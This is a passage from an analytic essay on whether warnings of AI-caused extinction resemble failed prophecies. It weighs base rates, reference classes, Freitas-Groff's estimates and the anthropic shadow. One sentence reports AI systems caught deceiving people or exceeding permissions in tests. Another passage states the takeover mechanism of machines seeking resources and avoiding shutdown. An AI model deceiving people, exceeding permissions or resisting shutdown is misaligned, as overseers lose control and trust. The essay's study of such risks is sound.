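William Miller's prophecy has all four features. He at first expected Christ to return in about 1843, and his followers only later settled on a day in October 1844. They believed they had to repent before that day or be lost. Miller had tens of thousands of followers, but most of the more than 17 million people then in the United States took no notice.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and demanded immediate measures to control population. Writing in The Washington Times (2013), Green and Armstrong count the fear of population growth and famine in the 1960s among alarms that had strong support from leading scientists. Ehrlich's prediction was wrong even if better crops averted the famine, because he wrote that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs".

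The swine flu alarm of 1976 started when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died after a forced march. Hansen and Tickner explain why experts took it so seriously. The virus was similar to the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. New strains usually appeared at a low level late in one flu season and returned as an epidemic in the next. One theory held that major epidemics came every eleven years, which pointed to 1977. Another held that deadly strains came back after sixty or seventy years, which also fit the timing.

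Time was short, and in the 1957 pandemic most of the vaccine had arrived too late. President Ford called in the country's leading flu experts, who voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and he asked Congress for $135 million. In this case the doubters were the small group. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, and a few politicians and campaigners suspected that the drug companies were motivated by profit. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely.

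No pandemic came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease, with 107 cases and six deaths reported by mid-December. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what people knew at the time. They may be right, but it can be reasonable to act on a warning that turns out to be false.

The last case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In March 2008, a few months before it was due to start, two men asked a court in Hawaii to stop it because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that for billions of years cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with more energy than the collider could produce. This warning has all four features, and almost no specialists supported it.

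### Scoring the eight

| Warning | Imminence | Urgency | Small group | Call to act | Source for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | | | | | |
| Atomic bomb, 1939–40 | Yes: "immediate future" | Yes: too late once Germany had one | Yes: a few physicists | Yes: start work on uranium | Einstein's letter; Frisch and Peierls |
| Leaded petrol, 1920s | No: slow poisoning | Yes: before every car used it | Yes: a few experts on poisons | Yes: stop its sale | Henderson |
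| Tsunami at Fukushima | No: no date | No: no deadline | Yes: a few scientists | Yes: revise the safety review | Okamura; Bayesian Investor |
| Covid-19, January 2020 | Yes: already spreading | Yes: doubling in days | Yes, but debatable | Yes: limit travel | Leung |
| **False** | | | | | |
| Miller, 1843–44 | Yes: a fixed day | Yes: repent before it | Yes: a religious minority | Yes: repent | Miller and his followers |
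| *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | Yes: the 1970s | Yes: act at once | No: leading scientists agreed | Yes: control population | Ehrlich; The Washington Times |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Yes: next flu season | Yes: vaccine needed in months | No: the experts were unanimous | Yes: vaccinate everyone | Hansen and Tickner |
| Black holes at the collider, 2008 | Yes: within months | Yes: before it started | Yes: almost no specialists | Yes: stop the collider | The Hawaii lawsuit |

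With only four cases on each side, the raw shares are too crude to use. If none of the four true warnings had a feature, its likelihood ratio would be zero. Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one imaginary case with the feature and one without it to each side. If t of the four true warnings and f of the four false ones have a feature, the smoothed ratio is:

[(t + 1) / 6] / [(f + 1) / 6] = (t + 1) / (f + 1)

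| Feature | True warnings with it | False warnings with it | Smoothed likelihood ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.6 | 0.17 to 1.3 |
| Urgency | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.8 | 0.33 to 1.5 |
| Small group | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1.7 | 0.8 to 5.8 |
| Call to act | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.55 to 1.8 |
| All four together | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.26 to 3.8 |

The ranges start from the same assumption as Laplace's rule, and treat the eight cases as if somebody had drawn them at random.

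Of the four features, imminence counts most against a warning, as we would expect from the argument about what any warning must contain. All the false warnings named a near date, but Okamura could give no date and Henderson expected slow damage. The call to act is no help in telling true warnings from false ones. Urgency is little help, and the only warning without it also lacks imminence.

Every true warning came from a small group, while two of the false ones had experts behind them. Critics of the AI warnings need the opposite result. But this is weak evidence, because it depends on including two false alarms with official support when there are plenty of false prophets who had little support to choose from instead.

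### How little eight cases can settle

All five ranges include 1, so none of the features clearly separates the true warnings from the false ones. The difference in the critics' favour looks largest for imminence. Only two of the eight warnings lack it, and both are true. Even if imminence had nothing to do with truth, two warnings picked at random from the eight would both be true 21 per cent of the time (6 of the 28 possible pairs).

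Someone who initially thinks a warning has a 10 per cent chance of being true could end up anywhere between about 3 and 30 per cent after considering all four features together. The resemblance could therefore be a strong reason to doubt the warning or a reason to worry more.

Small changes to the scores also matter. If we count Henderson's warning as imminent because the poisoning would begin within years, the ratio for imminence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the ratio for all four features rises to 1.3. If we judge that the people worried about Covid-19 were no longer a small group by late January, the ratio for all four features falls to 0.67.

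The choice of cases matters even more. If we replace *The Population Bomb* and the swine flu alarm with the prophecies of Herbert Armstrong and Harold Camping, all four false warnings have all four features, and the combined ratio drops from 1 to 0.6. A defender of the AI warnings could just as easily raise the ratio again by replacing Fukushima with a true warning that was urgent and imminent.

A ratio as low as 1 to 10 looks hard to defend. It would require at most one true warning in ten to have all four features, and two of the four true warnings here have them. But people remember the atomic bomb and Covid-19 because they were sudden and enormous. Warnings about slower or smaller harms, which are less likely to sound like prophecy, may be much more common and easier to forget.

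Researchers could do a better study by collecting every warning of serious harm in newspapers from chosen years. One team would score the features without knowing what happened, while another judged which warnings came true. If about half the warnings in each group had all four features, researchers would need nearly 50 true and 50 false warnings to estimate the ratio to within a factor of 1.5 either way. Lawless's 31 cases would be a reasonable start, but Mazur scored them for their sources and publicity, not for these features.

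Specialist knowledge, a fifth trait, seems to separate the eight cases better than any of the four. All the true warnings came from people working in the relevant field. Of the false ones, only the swine flu alarm did. Miller was a farmer, Ehrlich specialized in butterflies, and the collider's opponents were not particle physicists. The smoothed ratio for specialist knowledge is (4 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 2.5. This would mean little by itself, because anyone looking for a pattern in eight cases will probably find one. But Mazur found something similar in a sample he hadn't picked, and Clarke also puts expertise first. Szilard and Miller each belonged to a small alarmed minority, but Szilard's knowledge of neutrons makes it hard to compare them fairly.

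No list of this kind can include a true warning of human extinction, because humanity has not died out and nobody has shown that a particular warning prevented it. Einstein warned of a threat to ports, Okamura of a threat to a stretch of coast, and Leung of a pandemic that most people would survive. With no true extinction warnings to count, Laplace's rule gives an estimate that half of them would have each feature, which is only the rule's starting assumption. False warnings of the end of the world are easy to find, and the two in the table, Miller's and the one about the collider, have all four features.

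## Which past warnings AI risk should be compared with

Swapping two of the eight cases changed the combined likelihood ratio from 1 to 0.6. The base rate depends even more on which cases are chosen. It was 0.5 per cent for the failed prophecies and 58 per cent for Mazur's technology warnings, and a warning about AI could plausibly belong to either group.

### One case, many classes

Suppose a 60-year-old man smokes and runs marathons. Suppose also that 10 per cent of men his age develop heart disease within ten years, as do 30 per cent of those who smoke and 5 per cent of those who run marathons. He belongs to all three groups, so it isn't obvious which figure describes his risk.

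Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that we can classify the same event in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. He argues that the problem arises in some form both for the theory that probabilities are frequencies, where people often treat it as a fatal flaw, and for rival theories, including the theory that a probability is a personal degree of belief.

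Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, applies this to medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan replies that doctors would still have to decide which objective facts should shape those beliefs. For the runner, they would have to decide how heavily to weigh the cigarettes and the marathons.

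Hans Reichenbach, who worked on the problem in the first half of the twentieth century, advised people to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here that would be men of sixty who smoke and run marathons, but perhaps nobody has studied enough of them. The rates for the wider groups don't settle the rate for the overlap. If smoking and running are unrelated to each other, both among the men who fall ill and among those who don't, then:

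odds for smokers who run = (odds for smokers × odds for runners) / odds for all men

This gives the man a risk of about 17 per cent. But if running protects only people with healthy lungs, his risk could be 30 per cent or more. To find out, we would have to know how smoking and running affect the heart, and we can't learn that from any rule for choosing classes.

The narrowest comparison class for AI would be warnings that machines more capable than people will escape human control. That class contains only the warnings now in dispute, so a base rate has to come from a wider one. One option is to count other warnings, such as prophecies or health scares, and see how often they were right. Another is to count events, such as new inventions or the arrival of new species, and see how often harm followed, whether or not anyone had predicted it.

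### Prophets and climate scientists

In 2022, a critic studying philosophy and religion compared AI warnings with some evangelical Christians' belief that the end is near and with climate scientists' forecasts. The critic started by grouping all apocalyptic predictions into one class with a terrible record, and would make an exception only for a prediction that clearly differs from the others in a way that makes it more credible.

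The critic accepts climate science's warnings because the field has data, a record of successful forecasts and a basis in processes we can already observe. The critic argues that AI warnings have none of these and so belong with the warnings of evangelicals. The critic therefore rejects the estimates of the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 10 per cent for AI and 0.1 per cent for climate change. But the critic is unsure how much the religious parallel should lower anyone's confidence.

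The complaint that warnings about AI lack data is now only half right. By 2026 researchers have a huge number of measurements of what AI systems can do and how their abilities grow with computing power. They have also caught systems deceiving people or exceeding their permissions, mostly in tests. But they have no data on how a machine far more capable than people would behave. Evangelical forecasts of the end of the world have nothing comparable to these measurements and observations. Climate scientists also once lacked direct evidence. Joseph Fourier described the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before anyone had measured global warming, but unlike a prophecy, his account rested on physics that other people could check.

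The critic has good evidence that climate science has predicted well in the past. A review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 found that all correctly predicted warming and 10 got the amount about right. AI researchers, by contrast, have often promised too much. James Lighthill reported to the British government in 1973 that most people in the field were disappointed with 25 years of work. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which cost $850 million, ended in 1992 having achieved little.

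More recent mistakes have often been to expect progress too late. In 2016 a Google program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol sooner than many had expected. AI systems also improved much faster on several tests than forecasters had predicted. So the old failures show that people are bad at predicting when AI will advance, but not that they always expect progress too soon.

None of these forecasts was about a catastrophe. The critic compares predictions of rising temperature, which came true, with predictions of human extinction, which nobody can check yet. It would be fairer to compare predictions of temperature with predictions of AI test scores, and predictions that warming will cause civilisation to collapse with predictions that AI will cause human extinction. The worst predictions in both fields are still untested. Some intermediate predictions in both have come true, although climate science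 has the longer and more consistent record.

The remaining difference is continuity. Climate scientists expect more greenhouse gas to cause more warming, as it already does, whereas the critic thinks AI researchers and evangelicals both expect a sudden break in history. That description fits a warning that a machine will improve itself within days and seize control, but not the critic's own worry that companies will hand more and more decisions to programs that maximise profit whatever happens to people.

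Continuity with the past is also a poor test by itself. One aeroplane destroying a city would have seemed a complete break with earlier warfare, but Frisch and Peierls predicted it from physics that other people could check. They differ from Herbert Armstrong because he took his dates for the end of the world from scripture. The AI researchers don't argue from scripture either, so the critic, like Thelot, would have to show that their warnings continue the apocalyptic tradition.

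### Warnings with a mechanism

Scientific warnings of a hazard usually state a mechanism, rest on evidence that other people can check, and provoke disagreement among experts. Warnings about AI do state a mechanism: engineers can't specify exactly what they want a machine to pursue, and a sufficiently capable machine would find that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal.

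Asteroid warnings are a useful comparison because they are the best case of a warning that other people can check. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain the method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any that people have seen. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how big an explosion would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world. Together, these estimates give a probability for a catastrophe that has never happened to humanity.

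Some researchers have tried something similar for AI by estimating how much calculation a human brain performs and when computers will match it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions behind these estimates far more tenuous than those about asteroids. They also point out that even a correct estimate would not settle whether people would lose control of the machine.

The warning about the millennium bug was even easier to check. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so anyone who could read the code could see what might go wrong in 2000, and programmers knew how to fix it. AI researchers don't agree on what the fault is or how to fix it.

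AI specialists disagree about the size of the danger. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, compared with the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the specialists said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. This disagreement doesn't disqualify the warning, since physicists also disagreed about the atomic bomb in 1940. But there is no reassurance about AI comparable to the one physicists gave about the Large Hadron Collider.

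If we put AI in this class and used Mazur's 58 per cent, the base rate would be high. But most of his hazards were products, such as pesticides and medicines, that people were already using, so scientists could look for victims. The AI warnings are about machines that don't yet exist. Mazur also counted a warning as valid if the health risk was real, which is a much lower standard than a real risk of human extinction. The European study of 88 alleged false alarms has the same limitation.

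### Trains and electricity

Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist, told a conference that she wasn't worried about extinction from AI because people once had the same fear about everything from trains to electricity. A defender of the AI warnings looked for evidence of those fears and found none.

Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting and unprecedented speed of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad, perhaps without any symptoms until they attacked someone mid-journey. Newspapers spread the alarm, and by-laws required "insane persons" to travel in a separate carriage. The alarm was false and had some expert support, but nobody seems to have thought that railways would wipe out humanity.

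The fear of electricity was partly correct. In 1889 a lineman, John Feeks, died in New York when he touched a telegraph wire that should have carried only low voltage. His body hung in the cables for most of an hour, and New Yorkers demanded that the companies bury their wires. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, also campaigned against the alternating current sold by his rival George Westinghouse. Edison probably believed what he said about its dangers, but he stood to gain from the alarm.

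The search was informal and relied on the internet and a chatbot, so it may have missed an obscure warning that electricity would bring doom. But Landau-Taylor, who is much more sceptical about AI, also found no popular fear before the First World War that technology would end civilisation.

Guo's class is therefore large only if it includes fears of local harm. Some of those fears were right, and the others are mainly evidence that people exaggerate local dangers, such as those of train travel. Counting only popular fears for civilisation as a whole leaves Landau-Taylor's eight or so cases since 1918, so a critic can't use these lists to claim that there have been many fears of that severity.

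### The fate of the gorillas

The most worrying comparison is with the arrival of a more capable species. Bostrom pointed out that gorillas are much stronger than people, but their future now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines became more intelligent than people, as people are more intelligent than gorillas, our future might depend on the machines in the same way.

The base rate of extinction depends on which past cases are counted. Perhaps a dozen times, a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the older species has disappeared. By that count the base rate is 100 per cent. But people have also made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everyone, which gives a base rate of zero. When two sides trade comparisons like these, which forecasters call "reference class tennis", each picks a class that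 favours its own view and neither learns anything about AI.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), replies that some reference classes are still more plausible than others, and that collecting them shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate of the risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a machine with superhuman abilities across the board. He takes the comparison with other species most seriously. The main arguments for fearing such a machine are about intelligence in general, so if they are right, they should also apply to intelligent animals.

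The evidence from animals on whether more intelligent species endanger others is mixed. About half the species of very large animals (megafauna) died out after humans arrived, though scientists still disagree about how much the climate contributed. But humans are the only species known to have caused extinctions on this scale. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has observed that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

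Invasive animals also bring new abilities to a place that isn't ready for them. By one rough estimate that Freitas-Groff uses, each mammal predator introduced to an island raised a given bird species' chance of dying out by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced plant-eaters had no such effect.

One objection is that animals drive each other extinct through disease, hunting and competition for food, and a machine might do none of these. Freitas-Groff thinks these are all examples of a newcomer using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, which a machine could also do. A better objection is that people choose how to build AI and can test it before releasing it, whereas the megafauna didn't design us. The people giving the warnings doubt that this will be enough.

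Ecology may be useful even if these counts aren't. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators for assessing the risk from AI from models of populations and ecosystems. Using such indicators doesn't require deciding whether a machine is more like a human or a chimpanzee.

### Putting numbers on the classes

Freitas-Groff's own approach is to estimate a rate for each class and average them. He describes the work as rough and non-academic. For the chance that AGI would cause extinction within fifty years, his main classes give these results:

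| Class | Lowest and highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a newly capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in products | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

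The entries don't all measure the same thing. The figures for products come from events such as car recalls and drug withdrawals, which are far less severe than the end of humanity. The row for AI systems also contains a mistake, because its average is higher than its highest estimate. Freitas-Groff himself calls the statistical fit behind that row poor.

The row for inventions uses the half-success version of Laplace's rule, which gives a risk of 0.5 / (n + 1) after n inventions without an extinction. Freitas-Groff's lowest figure, 0.61 per cent, corresponds to 81 inventions, and his highest, 6.33 per cent, to about 7. He counted individual inventions for the lowest figure and broad categories of invention for the highest, so the same history gives estimates that differ tenfold.

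He gives the most weight to the species class, then to the known extinction threats, and far less to the others. His overall average for the fifty years is about 4 per cent using the arithmetic mean and 0.03 per cent using the geometric mean. His estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes.

### A range that covers almost everything

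His most extreme range, from 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹ to 50 per cent, describes the share of other species' resources that a newly capable species takes over, not extinction. He uses it as a guide to how much of the world's resources AGI might control after fifty years.

To get the top of the range, Freitas-Groff starts with the land humans use, about half of the total, and projects past growth forward until they use all of it. He is unsure how fast a machine would act. If it worked at the speed of human history, it would control almost nothing after fifty years. If it could fit all of that history into the fifty years, it would control as much as humans eventually will. He gives each possibility equal weight, which halves the figure from 100 per cent to 50.

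The bottom of the range instead starts from humans and their domestic animals' share of all living matter by weight, which is only 0.016 per cent. To account for intelligent species that never took over, Freitas-Groff divides the human figures by the number of species of great apes (8) or primates (450), or by the number of genera, which are groups of closely related species (4 for great apes, 72 for primates).

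These four divisors are alternatives, but 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹ is exactly the result of dividing by all four and then halving. This looks like a spreadsheet error. Dividing by 450 alone and halving gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, about 2,300 times larger. His ten-year figures suggest the same mistake. Their minimum is about a thousand times higher than the fifty-year minimum, although a species that keeps gaining resources should control more after fifty years than after ten.

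Even without the slip, it's doubtful whether we should count the other apes in the denominator. Freitas-Groff is asking about a machine that is superhuman by definition, and apes such as orang-utans are poor evidence about that because they can't do the things that made humans dangerous to other animals. They would count, as cases in which nothing much happened, if the question were what happens when some fairly clever animal evolves. Without them, though, humans are the only case left, and one case is too few to give a reliable rate.

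### Why the two averages differ so much

For the share of resources, the arithmetic mean of Freitas-Groff's estimates is 6 per cent and the geometric mean is 0.014 per cent, more than 400 times smaller. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

For the geometric mean, he turns each probability into odds (o), multiplies them together with the weights as powers, and turns the result back into a probability:

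o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …, and p = o / (1 + o)

His estimates for the megafauna show the effect. The share that died out is 50 per cent for humans, 6.25 per cent after dividing by eight great apes, and 0.11 per cent after dividing by 450 primates. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 19 per cent and the geometric mean is 4 per cent. Adding a fourth estimate of one in a billion lowers the arithmetic mean only to 14 per cent, but it lowers the geometric mean to 0.05 per cent.

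The largest estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, while a single estimate can bring the geometric mean close to zero if it is small enough. An estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next smallest value, which gives the smallest positive values even more influence.

The right average depends on what the estimates are. The geometric mean has some appeal when several forecasters have studied the same question and each has made errors of judgement. But if we think one of several classes is the right guide and don't know which, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. We multiply the chance that each class is right by the probability it gives, and add up the results. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the right class gives 50 per cent must end up with at least 5 per cent, however small the other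 estimates are.

By that reasoning, Freitas-Groff's 4 per cent summarises his classes better than his 0.03 per cent. The 4 per cent figure depends heavily on the megafauna. He acknowledges this, saying that people should worry more about AI the more they rely on what humans have done to other animals.

### If no class is good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor think looking for past cases to compare with AI risk is hopeless. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class, or set of similar past cases, and that AI differs from other cases only in degree. Past results are an excellent guide to the odds of a coin toss. An insurer's estimate for car accidents might change by 20 per cent depending on the data used, which the insurer can tolerate. Reference classes for political events are vaguer. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have treated the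 possible exit as a failed negotiation, a country leaving a treaty or a forced change of currency.

Narayanan and Kapoor put extinction from AI well beyond even these cases. Other people have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it, which are the main things in doubt.

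They also argue that we can't use forecasters' good records elsewhere to decide whether to trust one who puts a risk at 1 per cent or one who puts it at one in a million. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One reports it exactly, and the other never goes below 1 per cent. The second will greatly exaggerate some risks, but only those of rare events, and the usual scoring methods hardly penalise that. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing a difference in their records, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

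They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. They want policies that would help across a wide range of possible risks, even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

Several readers answered that uncertainty cuts both ways. If an alien spaceship were approaching, we would have no reference class for it, but nobody would conclude that it was harmless. And a government has to do something, even if that means leaving things as they are. Suppose a policy costs C and would reduce the probability of a loss L by a fraction r. If p is the probability of the loss without the policy, it is worth paying for when:

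p > C / (r × L)

A policy that costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is worth paying for if the chance without the policy is above 0.2 per cent. A government that rejects the policy because of its cost is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it has never written down a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a political answer to this. They think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to prove their case. One can accept that principle and still think the risk is high. The principle also fits poorly with their claim that restricting AI would probably increase the danger, because that claim is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation.

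They are right that the available numbers aren't precise. But the government in the example only needs to know whether the figure is above or below 0.2 per cent. If every reasonable class gave a higher figure, the government wouldn't have to choose between them. It does have to choose here, because the known extinction threats give 0.005 per cent and the newly capable species give 6.7 per cent.

### How the weights decide the answer

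Someone who can't choose between two classes can use both. Take the failed prophecies, with a base rate of 0.5 per cent, and Mazur's scientific and public warnings, with 58 per cent. If w is the probability that Mazur's class is the better guide, the prior is:

P(T) = w × 58% + (1 − w) × 0.5%

The last column shows what the geometric mean of the odds would give instead.

| Weight on Mazur's class | Prior from the mixture | Geometric mean of the odds |
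|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 29% | 8% |
| 75% | 44% | 25% |
| 90% | 52% | 44% |

Better data on prophecies would hardly change the prior, which depends much more on whether prophecies are the right comparison. With a 10 per cent weight on Mazur's class, doubling the prophets' success rate to 1 per cent raises the prior from about 6.3 to 6.7 per cent, whereas doubling the weight on Mazur's class raises it to 12 per cent. Critics have nevertheless spent far more effort on counting failed prophets than on showing that the prophets are the right comparison.

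The lower standard in Mazur's count also affects the prior. Suppose only 1 in 50 of his valid warnings would still have counted as true if the person giving it had claimed that everyone would die. His base rate would then be about 1.2 per cent, and the prior with equal weights would fall from 29 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Nobody knows the real fraction. Mazur's 58 per cent is therefore a reasonable starting point for a warning that AI will do serious harm, but a very poor one for a warning that it will kill everyone.

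No formula supplies the weights. To set them, people have to ask the questions they hoped a base rate would let them avoid: whether the warning rests on a mechanism that others can check, whether its predictions have come true so far, and whether the people who made it had the relevant knowledge.

A critic can also count the four features twice by using them first to adjust the weights and then again as evidence. Suppose the critic starts with equal weights, notices that the AI warnings sound like prophecy, and lowers the weight on Mazur's class from 50 to 25 per cent. The prior falls from 29 to 15 per cent, which is the same as multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio of 0.42. If the critic then multiplies by 0.42 again for the four features, the estimate drops to about 7 per cent, less than half of what it should be.

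## Whether our survival hides how often catastrophes happen

Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every list of such predictions has to be a list of failures. People on any inhabited planet could say that their world had never ended, however dangerous it was.

Someone replying to Briggs on the Effective Altruism Forum used this point to dismiss the record of failed prophets. They argued that we are bound to underestimate the risk of the world ending, because anyone who estimates it must have survived. Doomsday preachers may be very good at predicting the end of the world, they said, since we are only around to check the predictions that fail.

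This reply relies on an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Similarly, a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only large fish, so she can learn little from her catch about how many small ones are in the pond.

### The anthropic shadow

The idea comes from work on catastrophes in the Earth's distant past. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) examines whether our planet's history can tell us how often disasters strike planets in general. Ćirković noticed that an asteroid large enough to kill us all could hit tomorrow, but we can't find traces of one that hit in the past, because we wouldn't be here to look.

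In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the effect. It covers catastrophes so severe and so recent that nobody would be here now if they had happened. They illustrate it with a chart of known impact craters, which has no large, young ones. But we would see the same gap if giant impacts were simply rare, so the chart can't show that we underestimate how often they happen.

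Their main argument is a small model. Let P be the probability that a certain catastrophe happened during some period of the past, and Q the probability that humanity would survive it. Given that we exist, the probability that it happened is:

P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Their example is an eruption like that of Toba, an Indonesian supervolcano that erupted 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them. The other 500 have no eruption. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and people on only 50 of them, or 9 per cent, find an eruption in their past.

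The true chance, 50 per cent, is 5.5 times as high as the 9 per cent that the survivors find. In general this ratio is (1 − P + PQ) / Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If nobody can survive a catastrophe, no inhabited planet will have one in its past, whether such events are common or rare. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe us out.

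Ćirković and colleagues make the same objection to the physicists who argued that the Large Hadron Collider was safe because cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth. If cosmic rays had destroyed it, nobody would have been here to observe that.

"Anthropic Shadow" applies the effect only to hazards that could have killed our species or its ancestors, that are still poorly understood, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from the Earth's own record. The shadow doesn't affect estimates of the risk that a passing black hole will destroy the Earth, because astronomers can base them on what they know about nearby stars.

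### Ten centuries of luck

The dispute is easier to see with two imaginary worlds. In the dangerous world, people have a 50 per cent chance of dying out each century. In the safe world, the chance is 1 per cent. You don't know which one you live in and start by thinking both equally likely. Then you learn that your people have survived for ten centuries. The probability of that is:

dangerous world: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

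safe world: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

If survival counts as evidence, it favours the safe world by about 926 to 1. Of 1,024 safe worlds, about 926 should still have people after ten centuries, compared with one of 1,024 dangerous worlds.

Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow might object that you could never have found yourself in a world without people. On this view, you should take your survival as given, so its probability is 1 in both worlds and it is not evidence for one over the other.

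| How you treat survival | Likelihood ratio for the safe world | Probability that your world is dangerous | Risk of extinction in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 926 | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| As given | 1 | 50% | 25.5% |

The choice also affects what we can infer from the record of failed prophecies. If all 200 or so had predicted extinction and we took our survival as given, Laplace's rule would still give the next prophecy its starting 50 per cent chance of being right.

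Even if survival is evidence, it can't show that a world is perfectly safe. Surviving ten centuries favours a risk of 0.1 per cent per century over a risk of 1 per cent by only 1.1 to 1, because people would probably last that long under either. A strong prior can also outweigh the evidence. Someone who began 99.9 per cent sure that the world was dangerous should still think that about 52 per cent likely after taking survival into account.

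### Two effects that cancel

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the shadow disappears once we count our survival as evidence. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Thomas imagines Jack, who lives many generations into his planet's history. An eruption may occur before each generation, with an unknown probability. Jack knows how likely life is to survive each eruption, and he counts the eruptions in the geological record. Thomas argues that if the record is long enough, Jack should believe the true rate is close to the rate he finds.

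His argument has three parts:

- Life's long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare.
- Given that life survived, the number of past eruptions points to a true rate higher than the one in the record.
- The two effects cancel, so the record as a whole points to a true rate close to the observed one.

Suppose, using the figures from the Toba example, that Jack's people have lasted for eleven periods of a million years and found one eruption. He compares two possible eruption rates, 50 per cent per period and 1 in 11 (about 9 per cent). As before, life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption.

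| Evidence | Probability at a 50% rate | Probability at a 9% rate | Likelihood ratio for the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 281 |
| One eruption, given that life survived | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Both together | 0.0005 | 0.039 | 72 |
| One eruption, if eruptions were harmless | 0.0054 | 0.39 | 72 |

The second row shows the shadow. If the rate were 50 per cent, we would expect survivors to see one eruption in eleven periods, so a record of one in eleven favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. But survival itself favours the lower rate by 281 to 1. Together they favour the lower rate by 72 to 1, the same odds Jack would have reached if eruptions never killed anyone.

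This isn't a coincidence. If p is the chance of an eruption in each period and q is the chance that life survives one, the probability of finding k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is:

[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The last factor, qᵏ, doesn't contain p, so once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, he learns nothing more about how often they happen from the fact that life survived them all. The evidence is most probable when p equals k/n, the observed frequency. Ćirković and colleagues use the same formula, with different letters, when they extend their model to a series of disasters.

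Their figure of 5.5 is therefore calculated correctly, but it compares a known true rate with the rate that survivors should expect to find. Jack has to do the reverse and infer the true rate from the record. Thomas thinks that treating the record as a 5.5-fold underestimate neglects the base rate, like a doctor who reads a test result without considering how likely the disease was beforehand.

The same reasoning applies to catastrophes that nobody could survive. Jack will certainly find none in his past, but he should still conclude that they are rare, because he would probably not be alive if they were common. He shouldn't put the rate at exactly zero, just as someone who has tossed 1,000 tails in a row shouldn't conclude that the coin can never land heads.

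### Jill on Mars

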